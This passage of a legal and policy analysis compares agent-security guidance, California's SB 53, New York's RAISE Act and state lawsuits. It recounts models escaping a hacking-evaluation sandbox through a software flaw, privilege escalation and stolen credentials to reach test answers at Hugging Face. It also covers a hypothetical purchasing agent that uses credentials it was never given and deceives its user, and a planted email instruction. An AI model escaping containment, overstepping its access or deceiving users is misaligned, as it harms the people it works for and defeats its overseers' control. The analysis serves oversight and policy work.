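The agencies sort the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design or configuration, unintended behaviour, failures that spread between connected systems, and actions that nobody can trace or explain. Unintended behaviour includes pursuing a goal in ways the agent's designers never wanted. The agencies want companies to apply established practices, such as least privilege and zero trust, to agents because they don't think agents need a new security discipline.

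| | Five-country guidance | AI Guidelines for Business | J-AISI's evaluation guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileges | Least privilege, a verified identity for each agent and credentials that expire quickly | Version 1.2 has least privilege and data minimisation; the October draft adds managing agents' credentials | Tests whether the agent has only the information and tools it needs |
| Monitoring | Continuous | Version 1.2 has regular checks of the agent's history; the draft has providers monitor the whole service | Tests whether the company can detect drift and high-risk tasks |
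| Stopping | A person approves high-impact actions, and designers decide which ones those are | Version 1.2 has human judgement where serious harm is possible; the draft adds a circuit breaker and stopping procedures | Tests whether a person can step in or stop the agent |

Under the advice on approval, designers should decide beforehand which actions are important enough to need a person's approval. If the agent made that decision, a misaligned agent could avoid the check by treating an action as routine.

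The larger difference is in attitude. The five agencies advise companies to start with low-risk tasks, to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Japan's government encourages companies to use AI actively, and the FSA warns banks against being too timid. A manufacturer could follow both by using agents widely for tasks whose results it can undo, but managers who want quick savings will probably prefer Japan's advice.

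### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists further duties:

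- Every three months, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models.
- It must not lie about those risks, how it manages them or whether it follows its framework.
- It reports a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53's duty to follow a published framework makes a voluntary promise legally binding. The first alleged violation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The weakness of this approach is that developers write their own frameworks, and a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute recently found that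 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development in certain circumstances, though the finding doesn't show that SB 53 was the cause.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules under the Act, so New York could adapt it to agents without passing a new law.

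Under New York's RAISE Act, developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. IRMI, an insurance publisher, explains that each report must state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, and that members of the public can file reports too. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so an injured company can't use it to bring a claim.

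### Whether these laws cover deception and escape

SB 53 mentions both deception and loss of control, but its thresholds are so high that most cases fall below them. A California State Assembly bill analysis lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first three are unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury.

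The fourth, which requires no injury, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and the final law also requires that it show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

*California SB 53* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by evading the control of its developer or user. The law therefore covers models that act against their users, but only where the harm could reach that scale.

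The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested these definitions. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models ran in a sandbox whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetches software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gave themselves more privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials.

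Like the purchasing agent, OpenAI's models had a target and used credentials nobody had given them because that helped them reach it. But OpenAI had told its models to hack, whereas the manufacturer had only asked for cheaper parts, so the attack is weaker evidence about agents in ordinary offices.

KQED concludes that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody was hurt and the law excludes safety evaluations. That is probably right, but the reasoning is too simple. The exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. If the models had deceived OpenAI to get out, for example by disguising what they were doing, the state could have argued that the fourth category applied. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception, and the state would also have had to show the higher catastrophic risk.

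Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work isn't finished. Lowering the reporting threshold would bring in more reports of near misses, which are probably the most useful for learning how agents misbehave. The state would then need staff who can tell a serious escape from a trivial one.

### What lawsuits add

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of the AI law.

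Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight while it tested models it knew to be dangerous. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also says that groups of OpenAI's experimental agents obtained administrator access to important systems inside OpenAI. That allegation is especially relevant to insider-style misbehaviour because it concerns a company losing control of its systems to agents it operated.

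These are one side's claims, and no court has ruled on them. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that the reporting law had not produced. The figure is hard to interpret without details, since "lost control" could mean anything from a brief connection to the internet to a real attack. Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding those details, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the alleged obstruction as a central part of the suit.

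Other states have sent letters and filed lawsuits. After the attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In June, Florida had become the first state to sue the company, claiming that it hid serious risks of ChatGPT, the Associated Press reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. Eight more states sued on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

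The Florida and October suits are mainly about what a chatbot tells people. They matter for agents because a state could make the same argument against a company that advertises an agent as secure and knows it isn't. Private groups want much more. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development.

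Litigation has one clear advantage over regulation because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen AI agents. A general ban on misleading the public, for example, applies to a new technology as soon as it exists. But a suit usually comes after the damage, and it may take years to establish what a careful developer should have done. Litigation may also discourage openness. OpenAI published an account of the attack, and developers that see what followed may disclose less about future incidents. A clear duty to report, with some protection for those who do, would reduce that problem.

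Bonta also has an advantage over Japanese officials because OpenAI's offices, staff and records are in California. He can subpoena documents and ask a local court to enforce the subpoena. Japan's proposed amendment would let the government give orders to foreign developers, but the government would have to enforce those orders against companies that keep their models and most of the evidence abroad.

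### If the purchasing agent ran in California

If all the companies in the example were in California, the manufacturer would have no duty under SB 53 or any federal AI law to limit the agent's access, read its emails or keep logs. NIST and the five cyber agencies would advise the manufacturer to give the agent its own identity, but following that advice would be voluntary, as following the AI Guidelines for Business is for a Japanese manufacturer.

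The developer would have to follow its published framework if it were large enough. It would not have to report the leak, which injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. The purchasing agent deceived its user, but SB 53's category for deception covers only a model that deceives its developer. Customers are much more likely than developers to be deceived this way, and neither California nor Japan requires anyone to report it.

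As in Japan, the other suppliers could sue the manufacturer over a confidentiality clause, and the manufacturer could sue the provider, which would probably rely on a disclaimer. But evidence would be easier to get, because each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other before trial and subpoena them from outsiders. The manufacturer might therefore obtain the developer's test results without suing the developer. But it might not sue at all, because each side normally pays its own lawyers, and their fees could easily exceed what the manufacturer lost on steel bolts.

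Federal criminal law becomes relevant in the variant where a supplier plants an instruction in an email. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, punishes people who intentionally access computers without authorisation. It fits the original case badly because no person meant to open the price list. In the variant, the supplier deliberately used the agent to get the list, so prosecutors could argue that this was hacking. The manufacturer could also sue for theft of trade secrets, but it would have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep the list secret. The supplier would point to the login in the shared folder as evidence that the manufacturer had not.
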